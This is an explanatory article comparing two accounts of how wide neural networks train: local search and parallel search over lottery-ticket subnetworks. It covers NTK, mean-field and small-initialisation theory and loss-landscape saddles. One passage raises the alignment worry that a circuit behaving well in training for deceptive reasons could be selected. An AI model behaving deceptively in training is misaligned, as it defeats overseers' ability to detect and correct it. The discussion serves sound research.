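# How wide neural networks learn: local search from one point or parallel search over many sub-solutions

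## Two descriptions of how a wide network learns

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is made up of neurons, each of which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Neurons sit in layers, each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and a layer's width is the number of neurons in it. Engineers usually build networks far wider than the task seems to need. A network is overparameterised if it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data or to represent the target function. Such a network trains more reliably than a narrow one.

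Researchers explain how wide networks learn in two ways. In the local-search description, training moves one point downhill on the loss surface, and width helps by changing the surface's shape. In the parallel-search description, a wide network contains many small candidate solutions that training improves at the same time, and width helps by supplying more of them.

### One set of weights, moving downhill

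Training begins from random weights, the initialisation. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, averaged over the training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeats a single update:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

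Gradient descent keeps one set of weights, and each update moves it a short distance using only the slope at its current position. The algorithm has no list of candidates to compare or discard, so in this literal sense it is always local search, however wide the network. The dispute is about whether the path of the weights splits into many nearly separate paths, one for each of many small parts of the network. If it does, each part is in effect its own attempt at the task and "parallel search" is a fair name, but otherwise the name is misleading.

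A network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) makes the condition exact. Its output is

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

where m is the width, wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, aᵢ is its outgoing weight and σ is the nonlinear function. With half the mean squared error as the loss, gradient descent moves wᵢ in proportion to the average, over the training examples, of

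(y − f(x)) × aᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x) x

where y is the target. Everything to the right of the multiplication sign belongs to neuron i alone. The factor on the left, the residual, is the difference between the target and the network's current output, and every neuron contributes to it. As long as the residual barely changes, each neuron moves as if the others were standing still. Once some neurons have fitted part of the target, the residual shrinks for all the rest, and they may never learn what they would have learnt alone. Separateness is therefore a matter of degree, and it can hold early in training and break down later.

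### Where the parallel picture came from

The original puzzle is why gradient descent in very wide networks almost always reaches a global minimum, where the loss is as low as possible. The loss landscape is a surface whose horizontal directions are the weights and whose height is the loss. A point moving downhill on it can stop in a local minimum, which is lower than everything nearby but well above the lowest place on the surface. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026) reviews a large body of results showing that narrow networks have many such minima, and that finding the best weights is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for it. From these results, one would expect gradient descent to fail often.

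A second puzzle came from pruning, the deletion of weights from a trained network. Engineers could delete more than 90% of the weights without harming accuracy, but when they trained the remaining architecture from new random weights, it did worse than the original network. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a network, deleted its smallest weights to leave a subnetwork, reset the subnetwork's weights to their initial values, and trained it again. On small image-recognition tasks, some of these subnetworks matched the full network at a fifth of its size or less. Frankle and Carbin called them winning tickets.

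Two claims came out of this work, and much of the later confusion comes from treating them as one. The first, the lottery ticket hypothesis, is that a dense network (one with all its connections in place) with random initial weights contains a subnetwork that, "when trained in isolation", reaches the full network's test accuracy in no more iterations than the full network needs. The formal version uses a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights to keep. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held back from training) at iteration j with test accuracy a. Then there is a mask that keeps only a small fraction of the weights, such that the masked network, trained from the same initial values, reaches its lowest validation loss at iteration j′ ≤ j with test accuracy a′ ≥ a.

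The lottery ticket conjecture is a causal claim about training. Frankle and Carbin wrote that SGD "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights", and that dense networks train more easily because they contain more subnetworks among which training might find a winning ticket. They described the conjecture as untested.

Their experiment supports the hypothesis but leaves the conjecture open. They identify a ticket only after the dense network has trained successfully, then show what the ticket can do alone. The procedure does not require the same weights to have followed the same course inside the dense network. The claim that such tickets exist also needed a qualification. According to MIT CSAIL's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a project page from the laboratory where both researchers worked, the trainable subnetworks exist at initialisation in small networks but only from early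 in training in larger ones.

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo summarised the conjecture on LessWrong, an online forum where many writers on AI safety publish. In his summary, some subnetwork is already decent at the task at initialisation, and training strengthens it while damping the others, though he later added a note of doubt. Wentworth (2021), in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, thought this implausible for anything as complicated as recognising a dog. Other researchers had found untrained subnetworks that performed well once the rest of the network was deleted, but in Wentworth's view the deletion itself produced that performance. While the rest of the network is still connected, he argued, no neuron in such a subnetwork responds to dogs, so nothing would lead gradient descent to strengthen it. One participant in the discussion replied that a single dog-detecting neuron was too strict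 a requirement, because gradient descent could easily find a weighted sum of neurons that correlated with dogs, if one existed. Wentworth accepted that the right requirement might lie somewhere between a single neuron and an arbitrary pruned subnetwork, which leaves open how much of a solution must exist at the start before it counts as a candidate.

A later forum survey, *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, distinguished the hypothesis from the conjecture and concluded that the conjecture was undecided. The boldest version of the parallel picture appears in the comments below it. A commenter proposed that plain SGD works so well as a global optimiser because a large network can encode many candidate circuits, which are groups of weights or units that carry out an identifiable computation. On this account, SGD "explores an entire ensemble of solutions in parallel" and automatically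 reuses whatever computation the candidates share, which makes it exponentially faster than testing them one at a time. The commenter offered no experiment, but inferred that one or more of the best sparse candidates can be extracted after training. However, successful pruning is equally compatible with a single solution that leaves many weights unused. The more weights the candidates share, the less separate their searches are, because an update can move a shared weight in only one direction.

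The same commenter pointed to dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction of the neurons at each step. Frankle and Carbin cite a 2013 analysis that describes dropout as simultaneously training an ensemble of all subnetworks, where an ensemble is a set of models whose outputs are averaged. The parallel description fits dropout more literally because each step runs a different subnetwork. Ordinary training runs the whole network at every step, so the analogy can't establish how ordinary training works.

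Martinelli and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, published the most direct criticism of the lottery explanation in a May 2026 preprint. They accept the lottery ticket hypothesis but object to the metaphor, which they say makes three assumptions: that one winning subnetwork is enough for the whole network to succeed, that the chance of success grows with the number of subnetworks, and that each subnetwork's outcome is independent of the others. Together these assumptions would make training a "multi-start" optimisation, equivalent to many separate runs from different starting points. They report experiments that contradict this view, in which the surrounding weights made a winning subnetwork fail. They propose that added neurons help by opening directions along which the weights can escape bad minima.

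They also tried to measure how common the lottery explanation is. They found 3,788 papers that cite Frankle and Carbin's work, and searched the 2,503 they could download for passages that mention large networks, subnetworks and successful training close together. A language model cut the 3,049 hits to 188, and the researchers made the final selection by hand, adding examples they had found elsewhere. They ended up with 40 quotations, 29 from papers (four of them by Frankle and Carbin) and 11 from blogs, lecture slides and Wikipedia. The list shows that the explanation has spread from research into teaching. It doesn't show how many researchers believe the explanation, because the search looked for endorsements and some of the quoted writers offered the idea only as one possibility among several. The explanation still appears in recent work. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized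 Neural Networks* (April 2026) describes the full network as a "search space" in which training identifies the winning subnetworks, and presents this as part of the hypothesis itself.

### Three meanings of "parallel search"

Writers who describe training as parallel search mean at least three different things: selection, simultaneous improvement and averaging. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

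On the selection reading, the candidates exist at initialisation, and chance determines which of them are good. Training finds a good one and suppresses the rest. Kokotajlo's summary has this form. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Mannelli, Ivashynka, Saxe and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Its data form clusters in an XOR-like pattern (no single straight line separates the two classes), and a network needs at least four hidden neurons to solve the task optimally. In a good initialisation, the neurons' weight vectors cover all four quadrants of the relevant plane. If each vector lands in a random quadrant with equal chance, four neurons cover all four quadrants about 9% of the time, and ten neurons about 78% of the time. In the experiments, the wider network reached lower error except when noise made the clusters overlap too much for either size to do well.

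In the simultaneous-improvement reading, the start matters less. Candidates begin as weak tendencies, and many of them grow together, perhaps at different speeds. *Feature Purification* (2020) gives a mathematical version in which the candidates are single neurons and the target consists of d separate features. If a neuron's random initial weights lean far enough towards one feature, the neuron keeps growing faster in that direction than in any other, until that feature dominates it. With slightly more than d neurons (at least d to the power 1.001), every feature is sure to dominate at least one neuron. "Lottery ticket" here means a neuron dominated by one feature, and the finished network needs many of these at once, rather than one subnetwork that solves the whole task while the others lose. The forum comment about an ensemble of circuits also fits this reading, with whole circuits in place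 of neurons.

In averaging, several parts of the network each produce an imperfect version of the answer, and the output layer adds them up so that their errors partly cancel. No single part has to win. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and fundamental physics, one study explains a measured scaling law this way: wider networks have more lottery tickets on average, and combining them reduces the variance of the output. As in the central limit theorem, the average of k independent estimates, each with variance v, has variance v/k, so an error that consists mainly of such variance falls in proportion to 1/N as the network's size N grows.

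The local-search description also has more than one form. The account that Martinelli and colleagues prefer is geometric and applies to any wide network, whether or not recognisable parts compete inside it. A forum post, *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, instead describes learning as greedy. Once training has found a strategy that lowers the loss reasonably well, refining that strategy is easier than replacing it, even if a simpler solution exists elsewhere. On this account, several shallow circuits can accumulate in one network because each was the easiest next improvement, without any search over complete alternatives.

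### Five tests

The two descriptions lead to different expectations on five points that researchers can check by experiment.

| Test | Local search | Parallel search |
|---|---|---|
| Is one good candidate enough? | No. The surrounding weights change its gradient and can ruin it. | Yes, under selection or simultaneous improvement. Under averaging, several partial solutions share the work. |
| Are candidates independent? | No. They all respond to the same residual. | Nearly, at least for the part of training that decides the outcome. |
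| How does success grow with width? | It rises as bad minima disappear. Counting subnetworks does not give the rate. | The chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of independent candidates. Under averaging, the error falls roughly as 1/N. |
| Does one wide network equal many separate narrow ones? | No. Joint training changes what each part learns. | Roughly yes, if one takes the best of the narrow networks or averages their outputs. |
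| Do losing candidates leave traces? | Not necessarily. Unused weights may never have formed a rival solution. | Yes. Partly developed rivals should be detectable during training, and sometimes afterwards. |

The expectation about width follows from the two rows above it. If one good candidate is enough, and each of N independent candidates fails with probability p, the whole network fails with probability at most pᴺ. N can be very large, since a layer of only ten neurons contains 210 groups of four, and the count grows steeply with width.

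The XOR example shows how misleading it can be to count subnetworks as if they were independent. Each group of four neurons misses at least one quadrant about 91% of the time. If the 210 groups were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be roughly one in a billion. The true chance that ten neurons leave a quadrant uncovered is about 22%, because the groups share neurons, and if no neuron starts in a given quadrant, all 210 fail together. This dependence exists before training begins, and the shared residual then adds a second kind. A defender of the parallel picture can count neurons instead of subnetworks, which gives the right answer in this example but loses the combinatorial explosion that made the lottery explanation attractive.

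Results on the five tests may well differ between kinds of network. Martinelli and colleagues leave open that the lottery properties sometimes hold. They name conditions that favour treating units separately, among them shallow networks, linear neurons and orthogonal inputs. They regard a precise definition of "ticket" as an open problem. In deeper networks they expect more interference, because added neurons change both the signals reaching a given layer and how its output affects the loss.

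### What depends on the answer

If training only uncovers a ticket that was good from the start, a clever enough pruning method could find that ticket early and train it alone, avoiding the heavy computation of training the dense network. If the extra neurons instead help the weights get past obstacles, they are needed during training even when an engineer can delete them afterwards. The value of scale also depends on which description is right. Kokotajlo asked whether the conjecture would imply that larger networks keep solving harder problems, since they hold more tickets. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* recounts that Abram Demski, another writer on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), replied that this depends on how ticket quality is distributed. Extra draws from a normal distribution improve the best ticket only slowly, while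 extra draws from a long-tailed one keep yielding much better tickets. Alignment writers also worry that an unwanted circuit, such as one that behaves well in training for deceptive reasons, might be present from the beginning and be selected because it scores as well as a benign one. That worry relies on the selection reading. If training has to build complicated circuits step by step, an unwanted one can form only if its early, incomplete versions lower the loss, or at least do not raise it, and researchers would have some chance of catching it half-formed. Wentworth's doubt about ready-made dog detectors applies more strongly to anything as elaborate as a deceptive planner, though it does not rule out simpler fragments that training could later assemble into one.

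## Mathematical theory: what happens to neurons as width grows

Whether a half-formed part of a network can keep developing on its own depends on how all the other weights affect its gradient. The chain rule gives this effect exactly for a network with one hidden layer, which theorists call a two-layer network because they also count the output layer.

### One neuron's gradient

Neuron i contributes fᵢ(x) = aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) to the output f(x), and the residual is r(x) = y(x) − f(x). Changing a weight of neuron i alters the output only through fᵢ, so the other neurons affect its gradient only through r. This is true of the incoming weights wᵢ, as in the earlier formula, and of the outgoing weight aᵢ, which changes in proportion to the average of r(x)σ(wᵢ·x). Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues build a theory of learning on this fact in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025).

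Splitting the residual shows how strong the interaction is:

r(x) = [y(x) − fᵢ(x)] − (sum of all other contributions)

The part in square brackets is what the residual would be if neuron i were the only neuron. The neuron's gradient is its solo gradient minus a correction, which is the average product of the other neurons' combined output and the slope of fᵢ. When training starts from small weights, the correction is negligible at first because the others' output is tiny compared with the target. The correction usually grows as the fit improves, and it cancels the solo gradient once the network fits the data exactly.

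The one exception is when the other neurons respond to quite different features. The products in the average can then cancel over the training examples, which keeps the correction small even when those neurons' output is large. This is why theorists often assume orthogonal inputs or features, meaning ones with no overlap.

Deeper networks lack this separation because the extra interference that Martinelli and colleagues describe does not pass through the residual alone. With two hidden layers, for example, a first-layer neuron affects the output only through second-layer neurons, and the other first-layer neurons help determine whether those are switched on. First-layer neurons would therefore affect one another's gradients even if the residual were frozen. Most of the results below concern two-layer networks.

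### Two candidates for one target

A small example shows how much the details can matter. Suppose two candidates could each reach a target of 1 alone. Each contributes uᵏ, the product of k equal factors of size u. The factors start at 0.1 in the larger candidate and 0.05 in the smaller. The network adds the two contributions, so the residual is r = 1 − u₁ᵏ − u₂ᵏ. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the product of the other factors, so each factor grows at the rate r × uᵏ⁻¹.

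| Factors per candidate | Growth rate of a factor | What stays constant | Final contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | the difference u₁ − u₂ | 0.525 and 0.475 |
| 2 | r × u | the ratio u₁/u₂ | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| 3 | r × u² | the difference 1/u₂ − 1/u₁ | 0.9992 and 0.0008 |

With one factor, both candidates grow by the same 0.425, and the head start hardly matters. With two factors, growth is proportional to size, so the larger candidate's factors stay twice as large as the smaller one's and its contribution ends up four times as large. With three, growth is proportional to the square of the size, and the larger candidate supplies nearly everything before the smaller one has grown much. The same update rule can therefore average, share or select, depending on how the contributions are computed from the weights.

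Starting both candidates ten times smaller increases the difference between the one-, two- and three-factor cases. The one-factor candidates now finish almost equal, at 0.5025 and 0.4975, and the two-factor candidates still finish at 0.8 and 0.2. With three factors, the smaller candidate ends up with about one millionth of the total.

In all three cases the network fits the target perfectly, so the fit alone can't show which process took place. The example also shows that training need not suppress the losers. The smaller three-factor candidate's contribution grows about sixfold, from 0.000125 to 0.00075, and then stops because no error remains. If someone deleted the winner and resumed training, the loser's contribution would grow to 1.

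Unlike these candidates, real neurons can change direction as well as size, and they rarely compute exactly the same thing. But the three rows have counterparts in the theory of wide networks. A model that is linear in its weights has one factor per candidate. A neuron with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has two factors: its outgoing weight and the length of its incoming weight vector. Some attention heads, which transformers use to move information between positions in a text, have three.

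### The lazy regime: many weights that barely move

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but for small enough changes it stays close to its linear approximation:

f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + sum over all weights p of Δθₚ × ∂f(x; θ₀)/∂θₚ

Here θ₀ stands for all the initial weights and Δθ for the changes that training makes. The approximation is good for every smooth model at the start of training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training lazy when the approximation remains good to the end.

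A rough calculation shows how width can produce laziness. Suppose the output is the sum of m neurons' contributions multiplied by a scale α(m), and training has to change the output by about 1. If all the neurons help, each contribution has to change by about 1/(m × α(m)). A common choice is α(m) = 1/√m, which keeps the random initial output at roughly the same size whatever the width. Each contribution then changes by about 1/√m. In a layer of 10,000 neurons that is one hundredth, while the weights started at a size of about 1. With α(m) = 1/m, each contribution has to change by about 1 at every width. Chizat and colleagues prove more generally that a two-layer network whose random initial contributions average to zero becomes lazy as it widens if m × α(m) grows without limit.

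Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what follows from the 1/√m scaling, for networks of any depth. They tracked the network's outputs instead of its weights, using a quantity they named the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights p of ∂f(x)/∂θₚ × ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

The kernel measures how much a gradient step on example x′ changes the output at example x. In an ordinary network, it depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinite width, it no longer depends on those weights and stays constant throughout training. With squared error as the loss, the difference between the network's outputs and the targets is then a sum of fixed patterns over the training examples, each shrinking exponentially at its own constant rate. If all the rates are positive, training converges to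 the global minimum.

In this limit, the patterns of error, rather than the neurons, evolve independently and in parallel. Every neuron contributes a little to correcting every pattern, and training does not select some neurons over others. Jacot and colleagues note that the change in any one hidden neuron's activity shrinks as width grows, while the combined effect of all the changes stays significant. Of the three meanings of parallel search, only averaging applies here. The lazy regime is also local search in the strictest sense, because the solution lies right next to the starting point and the loss surface between them is nearly a simple bowl.

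Chizat and colleagues doubt that this explains why practical networks work. They show that laziness comes from how a model's output is scaled, and that increasing width is only one way to produce that scaling. When the output of almost any smooth model starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, the weights move only about 1/α during training. They also trained two-layer ReLU networks on targets generated by a three-neuron "teacher" network with known weights. With two-dimensional inputs, networks that started from small weights moved their neurons to the teacher's three directions, while those that started from large weights fitted the training data with tiny movements and never found those directions. With 100-dimensional inputs, the error on new data rose with the size of the initial weights until it matched that of the linear approximation. Convolutional networks, the standard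 design for images at the time, also did worse as they were made lazier.

According to the same work, a narrow lazy network with too few weights to fit its data converges to a local minimum, and better settings may exist further from its starting point. Lazy training is guaranteed to fit the data only when the network has enough weights to correct every pattern of errors from that starting point.

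### The mean-field limit: neurons as particles

With the 1/m scaling, neurons have to travel a distance that doesn't shrink with width, so they can still learn features. The output is now an average over neurons, and after a suitable change of time units neuron i moves at a velocity equal to

the average over examples of r(x) × (slope of neuron i's contribution)

In a very wide layer, each neuron contributes a negligible share of the output, so it moves through a field that the whole population creates, much as a star moves through the gravitational field of its galaxy. Two neurons with the same weights move identically, so the density of neurons at each setting of the weights describes the layer completely. Chizat and colleagues describe how, as the width m grows, training converges to a partial differential equation known as the mean-field limit. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen analysed this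 limit in 2018, as did Chizat and Bach. According to Chizat and colleagues, Chizat and Bach proved that infinitely wide two-layer networks reach the global optimum if the initial weights are diverse enough.

The mean-field picture lies between local search from one point and parallel search over many sub-solutions. Neurons don't act on one another directly, and in that respect they search in parallel. But the field weakens wherever the population as a whole has already fitted the target, so what each neuron searches for depends on what the others have fitted.

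An infinitely wide layer contains every kind of starting neuron in fixed proportions, so its initial mix does not depend on chance. A finite layer is a random sample from those proportions. In the XOR task described earlier, ten neurons sometimes miss one of the four quadrants. With a thousand neurons, each quadrant will hold about 250, give or take 14, and the particular sample hardly matters. The probability of missing a quadrant is at most 4 × (3/4)ᵐ, which falls exponentially with the number of neurons m. Once the sample covers everything the task needs, further neurons mostly duplicate existing ones, though a duplicate can help training escape a bad minimum if the two copies drift apart.

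The theorem's global convergence result applies at infinite width and doesn't establish how many neurons are enough for a given task. The diversity that is easy to guarantee with infinitely many neurons may be missing with a few hundred.

### Small initialisation: separate alignment, then a joint fit

Training from very small weights is the closest of the three regimes to a search over separate candidates. The gradient is zero when all the weights are zero, so a network with tiny weights starts near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Earlier researchers had found that the loss of such networks alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops. Kunin and colleagues propose a two-stage procedure, called alternating gradient flows, that predicts the order, timing and size of the drops.

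They call a neuron dormant while its weights are too small to affect the residual, and active once they are large enough. All the neurons begin dormant. A dormant neuron's utility measures how well its contribution matches what is still missing:

utility of neuron i = average over examples of fᵢ(x) × r(x)

Let ρ be the length of the neuron's weight vector (incoming and outgoing weights together) and κ the number of factors in its contribution, as in the two-candidate example. The neuron's direction changes at a rate proportional to ρ^(κ − 2), and its length at a rate proportional to ρ^(κ − 1). Because ρ is tiny, each dormant neuron turns much faster than it grows, so it turns towards a direction of high utility well before it noticeably affects the output. During this stage, the residual stays almost constant and the dormant neurons evolve independently.

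The stage ends when one neuron's accumulated utility passes a threshold that depends on its initial length ρ₀. The threshold is log(1/ρ₀) with two factors and 1/ρ₀ − 1 with three. For initial lengths of 0.1 and 0.05, the two-factor thresholds are 2.3 and 3.0, and the three-factor thresholds are 9 and 19. A longer initial length therefore lowers the threshold much more with three factors, which is why the third row of the earlier table had a clear winner.

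Selection can also happen with two factors if the candidates differ in quality and start small enough. The smaller the initial weights, the more the best-aligned neuron dominates. Suppose two candidates start at the same size and one grows at 80% of the other's rate. If their factors start at 0.1, the slower candidate's factors reach 0.63 by the time the faster one's reach 1, and both candidates matter. If they start at 0.00001, the slower candidate's factors reach only 0.1, and its contribution, the square of that, is 0.01.

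In the second stage, all the active neurons reduce the loss together until they settle. The dormant neurons keep the directions and lengths they had reached, but the residual has changed, so they begin turning towards the part of the target that is not yet fitted. The procedure repeats until the loss can't fall further or no dormant neurons remain. An active neuron can also shrink and become dormant again if the others come to fit its share of the target better, so a neuron that becomes active early may not be part of the final solution.

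Kunin and colleagues' fullest example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed limit p, as on a clock. They trained a network of 18 neurons with p = 20, representing the numbers by a signal made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learnt the waves one at a time, strongest first. In their estimate, the wait before a wave appears is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the wait about eight times as long, other things being equal. Their proof requires at least six neurons, each with a suitable phase shift, to capture one wave fully, so the successful candidate here is a group of interdependent neurons.

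In two-layer linear networks, which have no nonlinear function, many different arrangements of neurons compute the same thing, and the neurons' learning dynamics are coupled. To make the two-stage description work for these networks, Kunin and colleagues had to replace neurons with a set of perpendicular directions, each pairing an input pattern with an output pattern. In a simplified transformer, they found what they call a "race condition" between attention heads, in which the first head to cross the threshold learns the strongest pattern still available.

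A layer of H neurons can be divided into dormant and active sets in 2ᴴ ways, and each division can have its own saddles. In this theory, however, training passes near only a short sequence of these saddles, and the outcome of each stage determines what the dormant neurons move toward in the next. The process resembles a series of small lotteries, each for one piece of the target, much more than one large lottery for a complete solution. A wider layer has more neurons that could learn each piece.

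It is unclear how far the theory extends. Kunin and colleagues prove a match between the procedure and gradient descent only for diagonal linear networks, in which each candidate is a product of two numbers attached to one input. The match holds in the limit where the initial weights and step size approach zero. For other networks, they rely on partial derivations and simulations. The framework covers only two-layer networks, and they acknowledge that practical loss curves often show no visible steps. They suggest that a smooth curve might still consist of many small transitions, but we would equally expect a smooth curve if there were no separate transitions.

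### One classifier rewritten as many experts

Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla (2024), in *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble*, give the parallel picture its most literal mathematical form. They start from a classifier that assigns a probability p₀(y|x) to each label y for an input x, and change its N weights by small amounts Δwᵢ. Let z be the sum of the sizes of these changes, ignoring their signs. The fractions |Δwᵢ|/z add up to 1, so they can serve as voting weights. Rearranging the linear approximation gives

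p(y|x) ≈ sum over all weights i of (|Δwᵢ|/z) × pᵢ(y|x)

pᵢ(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × (1 ± z × ∂ log p₀(y|x)/∂wᵢ)

where ± is the sign of Δwᵢ. As long as the changes are small, each pᵢ is a valid set of probabilities, which Benjamin and colleagues call a neural tangent expert. A network with N weights is then a weighted vote of N experts. If the original classifier gives "dog" a probability of 50%, z is 0.1 and the slope of the log probability is 2, an expert whose weight increased gives "dog" 60%.

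When a new labelled example arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's vote by the probability that expert gave to the correct label. Benjamin and colleagues show that this update is almost the same as a step of SGD on that example, except that each weight gets its own learning rate, proportional to how far it has already moved, and a rescaling keeps z fixed. In this sense, SGD tests N hypotheses at once and gives larger votes to the ones that predict well.

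This supports the lottery explanation less than it may appear to. The rearrangement works for any sufficiently smooth classifier, including a narrow one, so it can't explain why wide networks train more easily. Every expert is a slightly altered version of the same starting classifier, and none has to be able to do the task. There are only N experts, rather than a combinatorially large number. The votes are optimal only if the experts are independent, and Benjamin and colleagues concede that they are not, since the experts share training data and the network's structure links their gradients.

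The experts are also fixed only in the lazy regime. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the experts changed less during training in wider networks. But in networks of ordinary width, the gradients soon stopped resembling the initial ones, and an update rule that relied on the initial gradients then failed.

Benjamin and colleagues tested a practical consequence of their theory. Bayesian votes don't depend on the order of the examples, so a network that behaves like a fixed ensemble should not forget an earlier task when it learns a new one. They trained networks on five versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Wider networks forgot less, except when trained with Adam, an optimiser whose updates depart from the Bayesian rule. The result is consistent with their theory, but also with other explanations. Other researchers attribute the benefit of width to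 gradients for different tasks overlapping less in larger networks, and Benjamin and colleagues accept that the exception with Adam could have several causes.

To describe networks that learn features, they recompute the experts around the current weights during training. The network is then an ensemble of adaptive experts, and each gradient step both improves the experts and adjusts their votes. This version covers realistic training, but it no longer has the fixed list of hypotheses that made the comparison with Bayesian testing so exact. After enough steps, the ensemble may have little in common with the initial one.

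### Tickets in the tangent space

Wentworth doubted that random networks contain ready-made dog detectors, and used the same linear approximation to propose a different kind of ticket. His tickets are the functions that the approximation can produce from the initial weights, one for each choice of the changes Δθ. Together, these functions make up the network's tangent space. The initial weights determine which functions are available, and training picks one that matches the data.

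His proposal answers his own objection, because gradient descent no longer needs a ready-made detector. It only needs some weighted sum of the output's slopes with respect to the weights, across all layers, to separate dogs from other things. Such a sum is far more likely to exist than a single suitable neuron, and gradient descent can find it because it uses those same slopes.

But "picking a ticket" is then a loose name for solving a set of linear equations, with one equation for each training example and one unknown for each weight. With squared error, gradient descent moves towards the exact solution nearest to the starting weights without comparing it to others, so once those weights are fixed, the solution it reaches isn't random. The tickets also overlap completely, since any blend of two functions in the tangent space is also in that space. Greater width adds unknowns, which makes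 it easier to satisfy all the equations at once.

Wentworth relied on evidence that the linear approximation works well for large networks in practice. Chizat and colleagues' experiments count against extending that to networks that learn features, and the two-factor example shows how badly the approximation can fail. The factors start at 0.1 and 0.05, where the output is 0.0125 and its slopes are shallow. Solving the linear equation for a target of 1 gives factors of about 4.05 and 2.03, but the real output at those values is about 20.5. Gradient descent instead ends with factors of about 0.89 and 0.45, because it recomputes the slopes at each step and they steepen as the factors grow. In a network that learns features, the available tickets likewise change with every step, so the solution that training reaches may not be among those available at the start.

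## Loss-landscape theory: how added neurons remove bad minima

If the solution need not exist at the start of training, the local-search description has to explain how a single moving point reaches it and why width makes success more likely. Martinelli and colleagues use the term "escape dimensions" for the directions out of bad minima that open when neurons are added. The mathematics comes mainly from Fukumizu and Amari, who worked out in 2000 what happens to a narrow network's minima when a neuron is added.

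### Splitting a neuron

Suppose a network with one hidden layer has settled in a bad local minimum. One of its neurons has incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, so it contributes aσ(w·x) to the output. To split this neuron, add a second one with the same incoming weights and divide the outgoing weight between them. The original keeps the share γ and the copy gets 1 − γ:

γaσ(w·x) + (1 − γ)aσ(w·x) = aσ(w·x)

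The wider network computes the same function as the narrow one for any value of γ. An outgoing weight of 2 can be split into 1 and 1, 0.5 and 1.5, or 3 and −1. A point in the narrow network's loss landscape therefore becomes a line of points in the wider network's landscape, all with the same loss.

The gradient is zero everywhere on this line, so every point on it is a critical point. Splitting leaves the residual unchanged, so the slope for each copy's outgoing weight is zero, as it was for the original neuron. The slopes for the copies' incoming weights are γ and 1 − γ times the original slopes, so they are zero too. Fukumizu and Amari proved, for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, that every critical point of a narrow network persists in this way in any wider one. Adding neurons therefore doesn't remove the points where the narrow network could get stuck, but it changes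 the loss surface around them.

### From minimum to saddle

In the wider network, the two copies can move apart. Let δ be a small change in incoming weights. Move the original's incoming weights by (1 − γ)δ and the copy's by −γδ. To a first approximation the two effects on the output cancel, and what remains depends on σ″, the curvature of the nonlinear function. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the loss changes by about

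½ × γ(1 − γ) × q(δ)

where q(δ) is the average over the training examples of (f(x) − y) × aσ″(w·x) × (δ·x)².

If q is negative for some δ and positive for others, then at every γ except 0 and 1, some δ lowers the loss. The old minimum has become a saddle, and that δ is an escape dimension. This move is impossible in the narrow network because it has only one copy of the neuron.

The exception is when q has the same sign for every δ. If q is always positive, the loss rises in all these directions when γ is between 0 and 1, so that part of the line still consists of minima. Outside that range, γ(1 − γ) is negative and the loss can fall. If q is always negative, the minima are outside the range instead. This same-sign requirement is the condition in Fukumizu and Amari's theorem, and it is harder to meet when neurons have more inputs. If the signs along independent directions were random, independent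 and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would all agree half the time for a neuron with two incoming weights, but only about one time in a thousand for a neuron with eleven. Real signs don't behave this way, so this is only a rough guide. The derivation also requires a smooth nonlinearity, so it doesn't apply to ReLU.

### Plateaus and channels

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025), Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues call the stretch of surviving minima a plateau saddle because saddles border it. They trained networks of one to five hidden neurons on a task with two inputs. When the neurons had no bias (an adjustable constant added to a neuron's weighted sum), 10% to 30% of random starts ended on a plateau saddle. These networks contained neurons with identical incoming weights, and networks of different widths stopped at exactly the same loss. When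 the neurons had biases, as they do in most practical networks, almost all the plateau saddles disappeared.

The weights can escape even a plateau saddle by moving along the line at constant loss until γ passes 0 or 1, beyond which some direction lowers the loss. Plain gradient descent won't move them along the line because the gradient there is zero, but the random noise in SGD may eventually carry them far enough.

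Martinelli and colleagues also found that long, nearly flat channels beside the saddle lines are a more common obstacle. Along a channel, the incoming weights of two neurons become more and more alike while their outgoing weights head towards plus and minus infinity. Halving the distance between the incoming weights doubles the outgoing weights and makes the slope along the channel about eight times shallower. Training slows so much that it appears to have stopped at an ordinary flat minimum. The researchers found channels from standard random starts on all the regression tasks they tried, and found more of them when the target was rough. In one experiment, a small push off a saddle line led into a channel in one direction and to an ordinary minimum in the other, so leaving a saddle does not guarantee a good solution.

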